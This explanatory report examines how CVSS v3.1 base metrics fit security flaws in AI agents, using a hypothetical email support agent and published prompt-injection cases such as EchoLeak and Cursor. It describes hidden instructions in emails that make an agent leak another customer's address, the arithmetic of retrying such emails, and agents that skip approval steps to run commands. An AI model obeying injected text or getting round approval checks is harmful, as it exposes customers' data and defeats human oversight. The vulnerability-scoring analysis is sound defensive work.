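# CVSS v3.1 base metrics and their limits for scoring flaws in AI agents

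## What a CVSS score is and what an AI agent is

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is a standard for rating the severity of security flaws on a scale from 0 to 10. Vendors include the score in their advisories to customers, and security teams use it to decide what to fix first. The standard dates from 2004 and belongs to FIRST, a US-based non-profit that helps computer security incident response teams worldwide. Two FIRST documents from 2019 define version 3.1. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* contains the definitions and equations, and the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 User Guide* adds advice and worked examples.

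CVSS was designed for conventional software, whose behavior the vendor determines when it ships the code. An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools to complete a task. Its behavior depends on what it has read, what it remembers and which tools its owner has connected, which makes its flaws harder to score with CVSS.

### Vulnerabilities, CVE records and scores

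The glossary of FIRST's guide defines a vulnerability as a weakness or flaw in how a component behaves that an attacker can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality is about who can read data, integrity is about whether the data can be trusted, and availability is about whether the service runs.

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program, a voluntary international effort to catalog publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, starts from nearly the same idea. The definition in its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) also includes conditions or behaviors that allow someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". This addition matters for agents because an agent that follows a stranger's orders has broken its owner's policy, even if no programmer could point to a faulty line of code.

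The program authorizes vendors, open source foundations, researchers and others to act as numbering authorities. These authorities assign each vulnerability an identifier, the CVE ID, and publish a CVE Record for it. Under the rules in force since August 25, 2026, a record must name at least one product that is or may be affected, give the type or cause of the flaw, describe it in prose and include at least one public reference. The rules do not require a severity score.

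Several of these rules affect agents. Numbering authorities may not decide whether to assign an ID solely on the type of technology, and the CVE Program names artificial intelligence as an example, so a flaw in an agent qualifies on the same terms as a flaw in a web server. They should not assign IDs for products that were never publicly available, which excludes an agent that a company builds for its own staff. They also generally should not count bypassing an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a vulnerability. On a plain reading, getting a malicious email past an agent's filter does not by itself warrant an ID.

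To score a flaw, an analyst picks a value for each of eight base metrics. Four describe how an attacker exploits the flaw, one records whether the damage crosses a security boundary, and three measure the damage. An equation turns the eight values into the base score. A short text called the vector string lists the values, and FIRST wants it displayed beside the score so that readers can see where the score came from.

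One of FIRST's examples is a web server that discloses the administrator's password to anyone who sends it a trivial crafted request. This flaw scores 7.5. The vector string, which begins AV:N/AC:L, gives each metric's abbreviation and a letter for its value. The attacker works over a network (AV:N), faces low complexity (AC:L), and needs neither privileges (PR:N) nor any action by a user (UI:N). The damage stays inside one security boundary (S:U) and consists of a high loss of confidentiality (C:H), with no loss of integrity (I:N) or availability (A:N). A stolen administrator password could lead to worse damage, but FIRST counts only the loss of confidentiality because the analyst does not know whether the attacker has anywhere to use it.

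FIRST also defines optional labels for scores: 0.0 is None, 0.1 to 3.9 is Low, 4.0 to 6.9 is Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 is High and 9.0 to 10.0 is Critical. The leaking web server is therefore rated High.

CVSS version 3.1 has three groups of metrics. The base group covers the intrinsic characteristics of a flaw. The temporal group adjusts the score for changes over time, such as the release of a patch or easy-to-use attack code. The environmental group adjusts it for a particular user's setting, including existing defenses and the importance of the affected system.

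### Who assigns the scores, and in which version

Base scores usually come from the organization that maintains the vulnerable product, or from a third party acting for it. For years the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a public catalog run by the US standards institute NIST, provided a second score. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026), the NVD takes in new CVE records within about an hour, and its analysts then add details such as severity scores and affected versions.

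That second opinion has become scarce. NIST (2026) announced in April that it would add details only to the CVEs it considers most pressing, and that it would no longer routinely score flaws the submitter had already scored. Submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST's analysts processed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind. According to Poleg (2026), who tracks the database month by month, the NVD rated over 90% of new CVEs in early 2024 and about an eighth by mid-2026. Most records still carry a score from whoever reported the flaw, so the vendor's reading of the eight metrics is often the only one available.

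Analysts can score the same flaw differently. The NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulnCheck as of 07/16/2026* (2026) compares the values chosen by VulnCheck, a security firm that acts as a CVE numbering authority, with those chosen by NIST. For CVE-2019-25716, the two agreed on seven of the eight metrics but disagreed on where an attacker had to be. VulnCheck judged that the attacker had to be on an adjacent network, while NIST judged that the attacker could be on any network. Missing information can change a score much more. According to the NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* page, its analysts assume the worst where a vendor withholds details, and they give a flaw published with no details a 10.0.

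Two versions of CVSS are in use in late 2026, 3.1 and 4.0. Version 4.0 came out on November 1, 2023, according to the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The database displays 4.0 scores where someone has supplied them, but its own analysts still use 3.1. They stopped issuing version 2.0 scores in July 2022, though old ones remain on file.

Adoption of CVSS 4.0 has been slow. In *Critical CVEs, CVSS v4, and the Adoption Gap No One Talks About*, Garrity counted 43,002 CVEs published in 2025, with about three weeks of the year left, and found that 25.9% had a 4.0 score. One database, VulDB, had published 49% of the CVEs with 4.0 scores. NIST and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, historically among the largest suppliers of scores, rarely published 4.0 scores. Garrity attributes the slow adoption to limited resources, tools that need changing, and a feeling that the new version adds work without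 adding much value. A flaw in an agent is therefore still most likely to be scored with version 3.1.

### One number for every customer

FIRST limits the base metrics to characteristics that are constant over time and across user environments, so that one score can apply to every customer who reads a vendor's advisory. The vendor knows its own code well, but it knows much less about each customer's firewalls or whether the product protects sensitive data such as hospital records. Vendors therefore typically publish only the base metrics. Customers are supposed to supply the environmental metrics, because they are best placed to judge the impact in their own systems.

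Where circumstances vary, FIRST tells analysts to assume the reasonable worst-case impact and an attacker who already knows the target's weaknesses and default defenses. If an attack works only in a particular configuration, analysts should score the product as if it were in that configuration, provided the configuration is reasonable. A configuration is unreasonable if, for example, the owner has switched off the security features or chosen a setting that the vendor explicitly warns against.

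CVSS base scoring suits what might be called a fixed flaw, one whose behavior is determined by the shipped code. A memory error in a document reader, for example, is the same on every machine that runs that version until the vendor issues a patch. The patch creates a new version, which has its own entry in the advisory.

Agents fit the pattern less well. The vendor ships a model and the software around it, but the customer decides what the agent is allowed to access and whether a person checks its work, and can later change either. Much of the harm therefore depends on the environment, which the base score excludes by design.

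Software libraries, which are packages of code that other programs include, pose a milder form of this problem. The developer of an image-conversion library cannot know who will use it or how. FIRST tells the analyst to score a flaw in the library for a reasonable worst case, in which a program passes it unchecked images from a network, and to write down that assumption. Whoever builds the library into a product must then rescore the flaw for that product, and the score may be 0 if the product never calls the faulty function. The same two steps are possible for an agent, but the second would have to be done by the customer who configures it, who may never have scored a vulnerability.

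### Severity and risk

Severity is how bad a flaw is in itself, while risk also depends on who is likely to attack, how exposed the system is and what its owner uses it for. CVSS rates severity. The NVD states that it "is not a measure of risk", and FIRST says it "should not be used alone to assess risk". FIRST added this emphasis in version 3.1 after people raised concerns that organizations were relying on the base score where they needed a full risk assessment. FIRST also treats the number of customers on a product line, the money a breach would cost and threats to life or property as outside the scope of CVSS.

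Some rules still use the CVSS score as a threshold. The payment card industry added CVSS to its data security standard in 2007. According to FIRST, merchants who process credit cards must demonstrate that none of their computing systems has a vulnerability scoring 4.0 or higher, the lowest score in the Medium band. The industry has since reissued the standard, so this limit is best treated as the 2019 rule. In one of FIRST's examples, a database flaw has a base score of 6.4, which drops to 5.4 for a customer who keeps the database off the public internet. Both scores are above the limit.

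Whether the eight metrics fit agents matters in practice because of thresholds like this. If a flaw in an agent scores 3.9 because the metrics do not capture what the agent can do, such a rule does not require a merchant to fix it.

### The parts of an agent

An AI agent is built around a model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model cannot send an email or move money on its own, so it needs tools, which are functions such as "search the order database" or "send this message". The developer describes these tools to the model in advance. When the model writes a request to use a tool, the surrounding software runs the tool and returns the result as text. The model uses the result to choose the next step, and the process repeats until the model treats the task as finished.

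The context is all the input the model receives at a given step. It includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, any documents the agent has opened and the results of earlier tool calls. Because a context normally lasts only as long as the task, many agents also have a memory, a store of notes or records that the software loads into later contexts. Some also have an approval step, where the software holds a proposed action until a person accepts it.

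In a prompt injection attack, the attacker gets instructions into the agent's context by putting them in text that the agent will read during its ordinary work, such as an email or a web page. The model then follows them as if they came from its owner. This is possible because the model receives instructions and data as one run of text. Developers can label which part is which and train the model to respect the labels, but the model still has to infer the difference from the text, and it sometimes gets it wrong. SQL injection exploits a similar confusion in databases, but programmers can reliably prevent it by passing a customer's input separately from the command, so that the database never runs the input as a command. Language models have no equally firm separation between instructions and data.

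### A support agent in four configurations

Suppose a vendor sells a customer-support agent to online shops. The agent reads email, looks up the relevant orders and writes replies. Its one flaw is that it obeys instructions hidden in the email. An attacker writes to ask about a late parcel and adds a line in white text on a white background, telling the agent to look up another customer's order and include that customer's home address in its reply.

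Each shop chooses how much the agent may do. Each configuration below includes the powers of the one above it. From B onward, nobody approves the replies.

| Configuration | What the agent does | What the hidden line can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| A | Drafts replies, which a person approves | A draft containing the address, harmful if the reviewer misses it |
| B | Sends replies itself | The address reaches the attacker and nobody has looked |
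| C | Also keeps long-term memory | A false note in memory, which can shape replies to later customers |
| D | Also issues refunds and runs code | Payments to the attacker, and commands that run with the agent's permissions |

All four shops have the same flaw, and the vendor writes one advisory for it. FIRST permits several base scores for one vulnerability when product versions, platforms or operating systems differ, but its guidance does not mention settings that customers choose. If several scores apply and the vendor gives only one, it must be the highest. A shop running configuration A would then receive the score calculated for configuration D.

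The vendor may be able to contest that outcome. Under the CVE Program's rules, numbering authorities should treat a default setting that enables direct exploitation as a vulnerability, but not a well-documented change that an authorized user makes to the defaults. A vendor that ships the agent in configuration A and documents the other three could argue that the shop is responsible for the refunds and the code execution, and score only the bad draft.

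## The four metrics for how a flaw is exploited

The first four values in a vector string are the exploitability metrics. They record where the attacker has to be, whether the attack works reliably, what access the attacker needs beforehand, and whether anyone else has to take part. All four describe the vulnerable component, which FIRST defines as the component that contains the flaw and that a patch would change. For the support agent, the vulnerable component is the product the vendor sells to the shops.

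FIRST's guide reduces each metric to a yes-or-no question, in some cases with a follow-up.

| Metric | Main question | Values, highest-scoring first |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | Does the attacker exploit the component through the network stack? | Network, Adjacent, Local, Physical |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Can the attacker exploit the flaw at will? | Low, High |
| Privileges Required (PR) | Must the attacker have authorization to the component before the attack? | None, Low, High |
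| User Interaction (UI) | Does the attacker need some other user to act? | None, Required |

### Attack Vector

The Attack Vector metric describes how remote an attacker can be when exploiting a flaw. Network (N) means the attacker can be anywhere on the internet, and it also applies when the attacker must be on the company's intranet. Adjacent (A) means the attacker must be within Bluetooth or Wi-Fi range, on the same local subnet or inside a closed zone such as an administrative VPN. Local (L) means the attacker either already has access to the machine, at the keyboard or through a remote login, or gets another person to do something on it, such as open a malicious document. Physical (P) means the attacker has to touch the device. Remote attacks score higher because FIRST assumes that more people can carry them out.

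Malicious documents cause most of the difficulty in scoring Attack Vector. The worked examples in FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1* (2019) include two flaws that a victim triggers by opening a PDF. The one in Adobe Acrobat is scored Local, even if the attacker emailed the file, while the one in PDFium, Chrome's built-in PDF viewer, is scored Network. The scores differ because FIRST's guide makes the vector Network if the flaw is in the component that receives the malicious data over the network, but Local if that component passes the data to a separate one that has the flaw.

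Analysts at the NVD apply the rule too. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Adobe Systems Incorporated as of 05/26/2021* (2021) records that they changed Adobe's rating of one flaw from Network to Local because the vulnerable component parses the file locally. The security company Flashpoint called this approach one of the bigger concerns with CVSS version 3, since a file-based attack counts as local even when the attacker is not a local user. Tripwire, another security company, complained that FIRST had left a Network value in one example, contrary to its own guidance, and had then added another example to explain the discrepancy away.

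An agent that reads mail can fit either half of the rule. One analyst might score the vector as Local because a mail service receives the message and passes it to a separate program, the model, which wrongly treats part of it as an instruction. This resembles a browser downloading a document for a flawed office application. Another analyst might score the vector as Network because the agent collects the message itself and mishandles it, as PDFium does with a PDF in Chrome.

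Network is the better Attack Vector value for the support agent. The vendor sells the mail connection and the model as one product and would fix the flaw by releasing a new version of it, so the vulnerable component includes both.

An analyst who separates the two can still cite Shellshock, a flaw in the command interpreter Bash, as a precedent for Network. In the attack FIRST scored, a web server received the attacker's request and passed part of it to Bash. A literal reading of the rule makes that attack Local, but FIRST chose Network because an attack through a web server was the reasonable worst case. Unlike the Acrobat flaw, Shellshock does not require anyone to open anything, and neither does a flaw in an agent that fetches its own mail.

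Another part of the guide supports the same value. FIRST tells analysts to use Network or Adjacent whenever an attack needs a network connection to succeed, even if it starts locally. Its example is an attacker who tricks a program on the same machine into sending sensitive data to an outside server. The hidden line in the parcel email works by getting a home address sent out, so it meets this test however the email arrived.

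Microsoft rated Attack Vector as Network for EchoLeak, a flaw in its office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that an attacker exploits by sending an email. This rating appears in Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025).

The attack vector is harder to assign for coding agents, because they read files on a developer's machine that an outsider may have written. In *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), Microsoft rates the vector as Local and explains that "Remote" in the title refers to the attacker's location, while the attack itself takes place on the local machine. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code* (2025) lists a Network vector for a later flaw in Copilot and the Visual Studio Code editor. *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a list kept by Luxembourg's computer incident response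 center, CIRCL, also shows Network for a prompt injection flaw in the coding agent DeepSeek-Reasonix.

The support agent could run into the same problem. If a shop exported its mail to a folder and the agent read the files there, the case would be much closer to the Acrobat example, and an analyst could defend a score of Local. Yet the attacker would send the same email, and the number of people able to send it, which the metric is supposed to reflect, would not change.

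### Attack Complexity

Attack Complexity is about conditions outside the attacker's control. With Low (L), there are no special conditions and the attacker "can expect repeatable success". With High (H), the attacker cannot succeed at will and has to put measurable effort into preparing or carrying out the attack first. FIRST lists several obstacles that justify High:

- The attacker has to learn something specific to the target, such as a shared secret.
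- The attacker has to prepare the target, for example by repeating the attack to win a race condition, a flaw that works only if events happen in a particular order.
- The attacker has to get between two machines and intercept their traffic, known as a man-in-the-middle attack.

The amount of effort makes no difference. Anything another user has to do belongs under User Interaction instead.

Heartbleed and the Kaminsky bug are clear examples of Low and High Attack Complexity, respectively. Heartbleed was a 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. An attacker sends a malformed message to a web server, and the server returns up to 64 kilobytes of its memory. The Kaminsky bug of 2008 affected nameservers, the machines that translate website names into network addresses. The attacker asks a nameserver for an address and immediately floods it with forged answers. The attack works only if one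 of them contains the right transaction number and arrives before the genuine answer. FIRST chose High partly because the attacker must win this race, and it added that the speed of the race does not matter.

Prompt injection also fails some of the time. NCC Group, a security consultancy, notes that a database is deterministic, so the same SQL injection input has the same effect, but a language model in most setups is not deterministic.

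Suppose that the hidden line works in 5% of the emails that contain it, though real rates depend on the model, the wording and the defenses. If each email has a chance *p* of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* emails works is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 0.05, an attacker who sends 50 emails has about a 92% chance of at least one success. Fourteen emails give slightly better than even odds, and 90 give 99%.

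An analyst could use this result to argue for Low. Sending fifty emails costs almost nothing, and the attacker can send the same batch to the next shop. The attack doesn't depend on knowing a secret, winning a race condition or intercepting traffic. NVD analysts lowered the vendor's rating of the Adobe flaw mentioned above from High to Low for almost the same reason, noting that they had identified none of these three obstacles.

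FIRST assumes that the attacker already knows the target's default defenses, including rate limits, so the attacker would expect a built-in cap on emails per sender. An attacker who can get a copy of the agent can also test different wordings on it beforehand and find one that works far more often than 5% of the time.

The argument for High stays closer to FIRST's text. FIRST illustrates Low with an exploit that has "repeatable, deterministic success", which an email that fails 19 times out of 20 does not have. The attacker does not control how the model responds to any one message. FIRST's race condition example also involves repeating the attack until it works. The Kaminsky attacker can retry automatically and with little effort too, and FIRST still scored that attack High.

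At a 5% success rate, High fits the definition of Attack Complexity better than Low, but it is misleading because it lowers the score of a flaw that anyone could probably exploit in an afternoon by sending emails with a script. If the agent obeyed nine such emails in ten, Low would be the natural choice. FIRST does not specify a success rate at which High becomes Low, so between those rates the analyst has to guess. Published scores vary. Microsoft chose Low for EchoLeak, while CIRCL lists High for a GitLab flaw that could let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue.

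The 92% figure is correct only if the attempts are independent, and they often are not. Some models are set up to be deterministic, so sending the same email 50 times to an agent in the same state gives the same result every time. Shops can also differ. If half use a model that obeys 10% of the emails and half use one that never does, the average is still 5%, but the chance that at least one of 50 emails to a randomly chosen shop succeeds is only about 50%. Any such variation around the same average lowers the chance of success. The chance also falls if a shop notices the first strange reply and blocks the sender. If the attacker reads the agent's replies and improves the wording each time, 92% is too low.

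### Privileges Required

Privileges Required (PR) records what access the attacker must have before the attack. None (N) means no authorization. Low (L) means the rights of an ordinary user, who can normally affect only their own files and settings, or access only to non-sensitive resources. High (H) means significant control over the component, such as an administrator has.

In its examples, FIRST rates a flaw in the MySQL database Low for Privileges Required because the attacker needs an account that can change identifiers such as table names. It rates a flaw in the search service SearchBlox None. That flaw allows cross-site request forgery, in which an attacker gets a logged-in user's browser to send a request the user never intended. When the victim clicks a crafted link, the server carries out the request with the victim's permissions, which can include creating accounts. FIRST explains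 that "the attacker lets the victim perform the action on the attacker's behalf".

The support agent is in the same position as that browser. The person who writes about a late parcel has no account with the shop's systems, but the agent does, and it uses its own access to look up another customer's order. Privileges Required is therefore None in all four configurations, whatever the agent is allowed to do. FIRST tells analysts to compare what the attacker could do before and after the attack, and to record the difference in the impact metrics. Readers of an agent's advisory can't tell from "Privileges Required: None" how much access the agent has.

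The value of Privileges Required is less obvious when the attacker needs an account. If the agent answers only registered customers but registering takes a minute, one of FIRST's examples suggests that the value is still Low rather than None. In that example, an attacker needs access to a virtual machine on the target host to exploit a VMware flaw. FIRST notes that such access is easy to get where several customers share the host, but still scores the metric as Low.

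By that logic, a free account and a carefully controlled one can receive the same value. vuln.today's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a running list of prompt injection CVEs, has examples of both. Any logged-in GitHub user could file a bug report with the nnU-Net software project and steer the agent that sorted the reports. A flaw in GitLab's agent features required a valid account on the Enterprise Edition. The support agent would still be scored None under FIRST's configuration rule, as long as a shop could reasonably set it to answer strangers.

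Agents also read from sources that have their own access controls. An attacker may need permission to edit a shared document that the agent will later open. That permission is a privilege on the document store, while FIRST defines Privileges Required in terms of authorization to the vulnerable component, which is the agent. A strict reading therefore gives None, but an analyst who considers everything the attacker needs could easily choose Low.

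The Privileges Required score can depend on which attacker the scorer imagines, as it does for a flaw in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. MITRE's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025), the official CVE record, rates the metric Low. The NVD's vector, reproduced in cve.yack.one's *CVE-2025-54135*, rates it None. Both pages use the same description, which does not identify where the injected text comes from. Low would suit a contributor with write access to the project, while None would suit a stranger with a web page.

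### User Interaction

User Interaction records whether a human other than the attacker has to take part. The value is None (N) if the attacker can exploit the flaw without any user acting, and Required (R) if a user must first do something, such as open a file or click a link. FIRST also mentions a "user-initiated process" as a possible participant but does not explain what that phrase covers.

Only humans count as users, so replacing an employee with an agent can raise the score. An attack requires user interaction if a clerk opens the parcel email and falls for a trick in it, but not if an agent opens the same email and obeys the hidden line.

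Many agents, however, read a message only because someone asked them to do something. A shop employee might ask for a summary of the day's complaints, and the agent would open the attacker's email along with the rest. FIRST's examples suggest that this request counts as user interaction, because FIRST chose Required for two flaws where the victim does nothing unusual. One is Badlock, a flaw in the protocols that Windows machines use to manage accounts and share files. The attacker intercepts a connection and then, in FIRST's words, "must wait for an action to occur", such as the victim sharing a printer or adding a user account. The other is a flaw in the web application Cantemo Portal, where the victim only has to open a page on which the attacker has stored a script.

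Microsoft scored User Interaction as None for EchoLeak, which does not fit this pattern. According to PT Security's *Microsoft · M365 Copilot · CVE-2025-32711*, the attacker's email stays in the mailbox until the user asks Copilot for help with a routine task. Copilot then retrieves the email into its context and follows the email's hidden instructions.

Microsoft may have chosen None for EchoLeak because the user never has to open the email or know that it exists, and someone with an office assistant will soon ask it something. Intruder records that Microsoft chose Required for another flaw in the same product, an open redirect. An open redirect sends people who follow a crafted link to a site the attacker chose, so it depends on the user acting on something the attacker made. That is a sensible distinction, and None gives customers a better idea of the danger from EchoLeak. But the Badlock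 victim is just as unaware of the attacker, and Required is easier to defend under FIRST's wording.

User Interaction is simpler to score when an agent works on its own schedule. FIRST scores it as None for the MySQL flaw because the database automatically copies the attacker's input to other servers. FIRST also chooses None for a firmware flaw that an attacker can exploit only after a computer wakes from sleep, since many computers go to sleep on their own.

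The support agent reads incoming mail without waiting for a request, so User Interaction is None from configuration B onward. The closest published match is OpenHuman, a desktop assistant whose background agents check connected Gmail, Slack and Notion accounts every 20 minutes by default. For OpenHuman's prompt injection flaw, vuln.today lists a vector that begins AV:N/AC:H/PR:N/UI:N, the same values given above for the support agent in configuration B. A second OpenHuman flaw, published the same day, is scored Required because the victim must first have connected the assistant to a malicious tool server, and that single act of setup counts as interaction.

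In configuration A, where a person approves each reply, User Interaction is Required, though this is debatable. One could argue that the exploit is complete once the model has obeyed the attacker and written the draft, and that the approval click only allows the harm. But FIRST's glossary favors Required, because it defines a successful attack as one that causes some harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. The address has not leaked while the draft is visible only to an employee who is allowed to see the order anyway, so the attack needs the click to succeed. The value is the same whether the reviewer reads every line or approves everything by reflex. Version 4.0 divides Required into Passive and Active, as Sophos notes.

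An approval step also counts as user interaction only if the attacker cannot get around it. Cursor asked for permission before its agent edited certain sensitive settings files, but not before it created them. If such a file did not exist, an attacker could have the agent create one and run commands without approval. MITRE's record rates User Interaction for this flaw as None. According to vuln.today, a crafted prompt could turn on a setting in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools that let the agent run a command without asking for consent.

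Another weakness of the support agent's approval step is that the shop can turn it off. If configuration B is a reasonable way to run the product, a single published score must use None, even for shops that check every reply.

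## Scope and the three impact metrics

The remaining four base metrics, Scope, Confidentiality, Integrity and Availability, describe the damage.

### When Scope changes

Scope depends on the vulnerable component and the impacted component, which suffers the damage. The two are often the same program.

To decide whether a boundary lies between the vulnerable component and the affected resources, the analyst looks for security authorities. FIRST defines a security authority as a mechanism that sets and enforces the rules on who or what may access which resources. Examples include an operating system and a sandbox, which confines a program to a limited set of files and functions. Everything under one authority belongs to the same security scope. Scope is Changed (C) if an attacker can use the flaw to affect resources outside the vulnerable component's security scope, and Unchanged (U) if not.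 Changed gives the higher score.

In one of the guide's examples, a flaw lets someone inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer, read or delete files on the host, the real computer that runs it. This changes Scope because the virtual machine and the host each control access to their own files. In another example, cross-site scripting, a flawed website passes an attacker's script to visitors and their browsers run it. This also changes Scope because the flaw is in the website but the damage occurs in the browser, which has a different authority.

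SQL injection usually leaves Scope Unchanged, even though the web application and its database are separate programs. FIRST assumes that the two share credentials, which puts them in the same security scope. Under a related rule, a component that works solely for one application belongs to that application's scope, even if it has its own access controls.

Analysts find these distinctions hard to apply. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 CVSS users with an average of 6.5 years' experience. For each of five flaws, about 60% of participants rated Scope as Unchanged and 40% as Changed. Most were therefore wrong about the two cross-site scripting flaws, for which the correct answer was Changed; Unchanged was correct for the other three. One participant wrote that asking ten people about Scope amounts to "10 coin tosses". An earlier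 research team had left Scope out of a similar experiment because even the designers of CVSS disagreed about it. Version 4.0 drops Scope and rates the damage to the vulnerable system and to other systems separately, according to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023).

### Tools as valid paths

The guide's most relevant example for agents is an application that gives its users restricted access to resources it shares with components in other security scopes, such as system files. If an attacker exploits a flaw in the application to reach resources that should be off limits, FIRST says that Scope stays Unchanged because there is already "a valid path across the trust boundary".

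In the guide's next example, by contrast, a web application lets users read and edit files only in its own installation folders. If a flaw exposes unrelated operating system files, Scope is Changed.

The support agent closely resembles the application with the valid path. Customers have restricted access to the order system because they can ask the agent about their own parcels. The hidden line uses the same path to fetch somebody else's order. In configuration D, the refund tool is another path the shop opened on purpose. FIRST also notes that when Scope changes, the flaw is usually in the component that enforces the boundary. When the agent issues a fraudulent refund, the payment system's access control works as intended, since the agent has permission to issue refunds. On a strict reading, Scope is therefore Unchanged.

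Under that reading, Scope is Changed if an attacker uses a flaw in a mail-only agent to break into the payment system, but Unchanged if the owner has already connected the agent to that system, even though the attacker takes the same money. Each tool the owner adds increases the possible damage and removes a boundary whose crossing would have raised the score.

Published scores for agent flaws often set Scope to Unchanged. The public vulnerability database GCVE lists Unchanged for a flaw in MoviePilot, an open source program whose agent reads web pages and torrent listings. Text planted in either could make the agent run any command on its host. Amazon also chose Unchanged for the flaw that let an agent skip the consent step, which led to code running on the host. Shellshock is a closer precedent for both flaws, so neither needs the valid-path rule. Bash ran under the operating system's authority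 and the attacker took over that same operating system, so FIRST found no change of Scope. GitLab also chose Unchanged for a flaw that could make its agent run commands in other users' names.

The case for scoring Scope as Changed starts with the specification's definition of Scope, which has no exception for existing paths. The mail service, the payment processor and the order system each control who may use them. They also serve more than the agent, so the rule that places a component in an application's scope if it works solely for that application does not apply.

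The MySQL flaw also supports this side. MySQL copies the attacker's input to remote databases, where that input runs with high privileges. FIRST scored Scope as Changed because the damage is on the remote servers, even though their owner set up the copying deliberately. An agent that carries an attacker's text from a mailbox into a payment system does something similar.

Whether an attack crosses a security boundary can also depend on who the attacker is. The developers of XWiki, a program for running wikis, have discussed this in a forum thread titled *Subsequent system impact/changed scope in CVSS calculation for security advisories*. Users with XWiki's "programming right" can already do anything on the host, so for them an attack that reaches the host arguably crosses no boundary. The boundary may still exist for users without that right. The stranger asking about a parcel is like a user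 without the right, because the shop gave the refund tool to the agent and not to the stranger.

For the leaked address, Unchanged is easier to defend because the attack matches the guide's example almost exactly. Changed is the better value if the attacker uses the code tool in configuration D to reach another machine on the shop's network, because a different authority controls that machine and customers have no access to it.

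The GCVE (2025) entry for EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, contains two different vectors. Microsoft rated Scope as Changed and Integrity as Low, for a score of 9.3. The National Vulnerability Database's analysts rated Scope as Unchanged and Integrity as None, for a score of 7.5. Their vector is identical to the one for FIRST's leaking web server. The difference in Scope accounts for 1.1 of the 1.8 points between the two scores.

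Microsoft's Scope ratings vary across Copilot flaws. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists Scope as Changed for another information leak, with the same eight metric values as EchoLeak, while STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-53787* (2025) lists it as Unchanged for a leak in Copilot's Business Chat. The Business Chat entry doesn't describe the flaw, so outsiders cannot tell whether the attacks differed or were only scored differently.

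Missing information can also lower the score. For CVE-2025-21416, NVD analysts replaced the vendor's Scope value of Changed with Unchanged because nobody had identified a security boundary that the attack crossed.

### Confidentiality, Integrity and Availability

Each impact metric has three values, which FIRST defines as follows.

| Metric | None (N) | Low (L) | High (H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality (C) | No loss | The attacker gets some restricted information but cannot choose what, or the loss is limited. There is no direct, serious loss. | The attacker gets all the information in the component, or gets some whose disclosure has a direct, serious impact. |
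| Integrity (I) | No loss | The attacker can change some data but cannot control the consequence, or the amount is limited. There is no direct, serious impact. | The attacker can change all the data the component protects, or can change some with direct, serious consequences. |
| Availability (A) | No loss | The service slows down or is interrupted, but the attacker cannot shut it off completely. There is no direct, serious consequence. | The attacker can shut the service off completely, or can deny part of it with direct, serious consequences. |

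Availability covers only the service, not its data. If an attacker deletes every file on a web server, FIRST counts only a loss of Integrity, because the server is still running. Many analysts do not know this rule. When Wunder and colleagues asked what Availability covers, 57% of participants included data and 38% answered correctly.

The three impact metrics describe damage to one component. If Scope is Unchanged, the analyst rates the damage to the vulnerable component. If Scope is Changed, the analyst rates the component with the most damage. A flaw that lets an agent damage five systems therefore gets one set of values, and CVSS has no metric for the number of systems.

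When Scope is Unchanged because of a valid path, a literal reading requires the impact metrics to reflect only the agent. A fraudulent refund would then go unrecorded, because it changes nothing in the agent itself. FIRST is very unlikely to have intended this, since its valid-path example is about an attacker reaching forbidden resources, but it does not explain how to record such damage. The sensible solution is to treat the data and functions that the attacker reaches through the agent as if they were the agent's own.

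### What the analyst may count

Under FIRST's rules, analysts score only what the attacker gains. If an attacker could already read a file and can now also change it, the analyst scores a loss of Integrity but not of Confidentiality. If the attacker goes from partial to full access, the analyst records the final level rather than the difference.

The stranger with the parcel question starts with no access, so everything the agent does on the stranger's behalf counts as impact. If the hidden line came from an employee who was already allowed to see every order, the address in the reply would give that employee no new access, and Confidentiality would be None.

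The guide also limits analysts to a "reasonable final impact", one they are confident the attacker can achieve. This is why FIRST scores only a Confidentiality loss for the leaking web server. In a companion example, an ordinary user tricks a machine's operating system into disclosing the same kind of password. That user can log back in as the administrator, so FIRST rates all three impacts High and the score is 7.8.

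For an agent, this confidence depends on knowing its tools. The vendor of the support agent knows that configuration D includes refunds and code execution, but not whether a particular shop keeps a supplier's password where the code tool could access it. An analyst who follows the rule would score only what an attacker could do with the tools that come with the product. Even then, the agent may combine those tools in ways nobody tested, or stop halfway through a task, so careful analysts could disagree about which impacts to score.

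For the leaked home address, High is a better Confidentiality value than Low, even though each successful email reveals only one address. The attacker chooses the customer and can send another email about the next order. Even if only 5% of emails work, each address takes about 20 emails on average, which a script can send. FIRST counts repetition under Availability, where a flaw that leaks a little memory each time is High if repeated attacks eventually stop the service. By the same logic, the final Confidentiality impact is the loss of the whole customer list. The argument is weaker if the product limits how many orders the agent can look up.

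The impact metrics mostly exclude effects on people. They measure effects on components, which are hardware or software, and when a web server crashes, FIRST treats the effect on its users as secondary. If a flaw leaks a customer's address, the metrics count the loss of data but not any stalking that results from it.

### Decisions, payments, physical actions and costs

The three impact metrics describe effects on data and services. An agent also makes decisions and acts on them, and some of the resulting harm is hard to assign to any of the three metrics.

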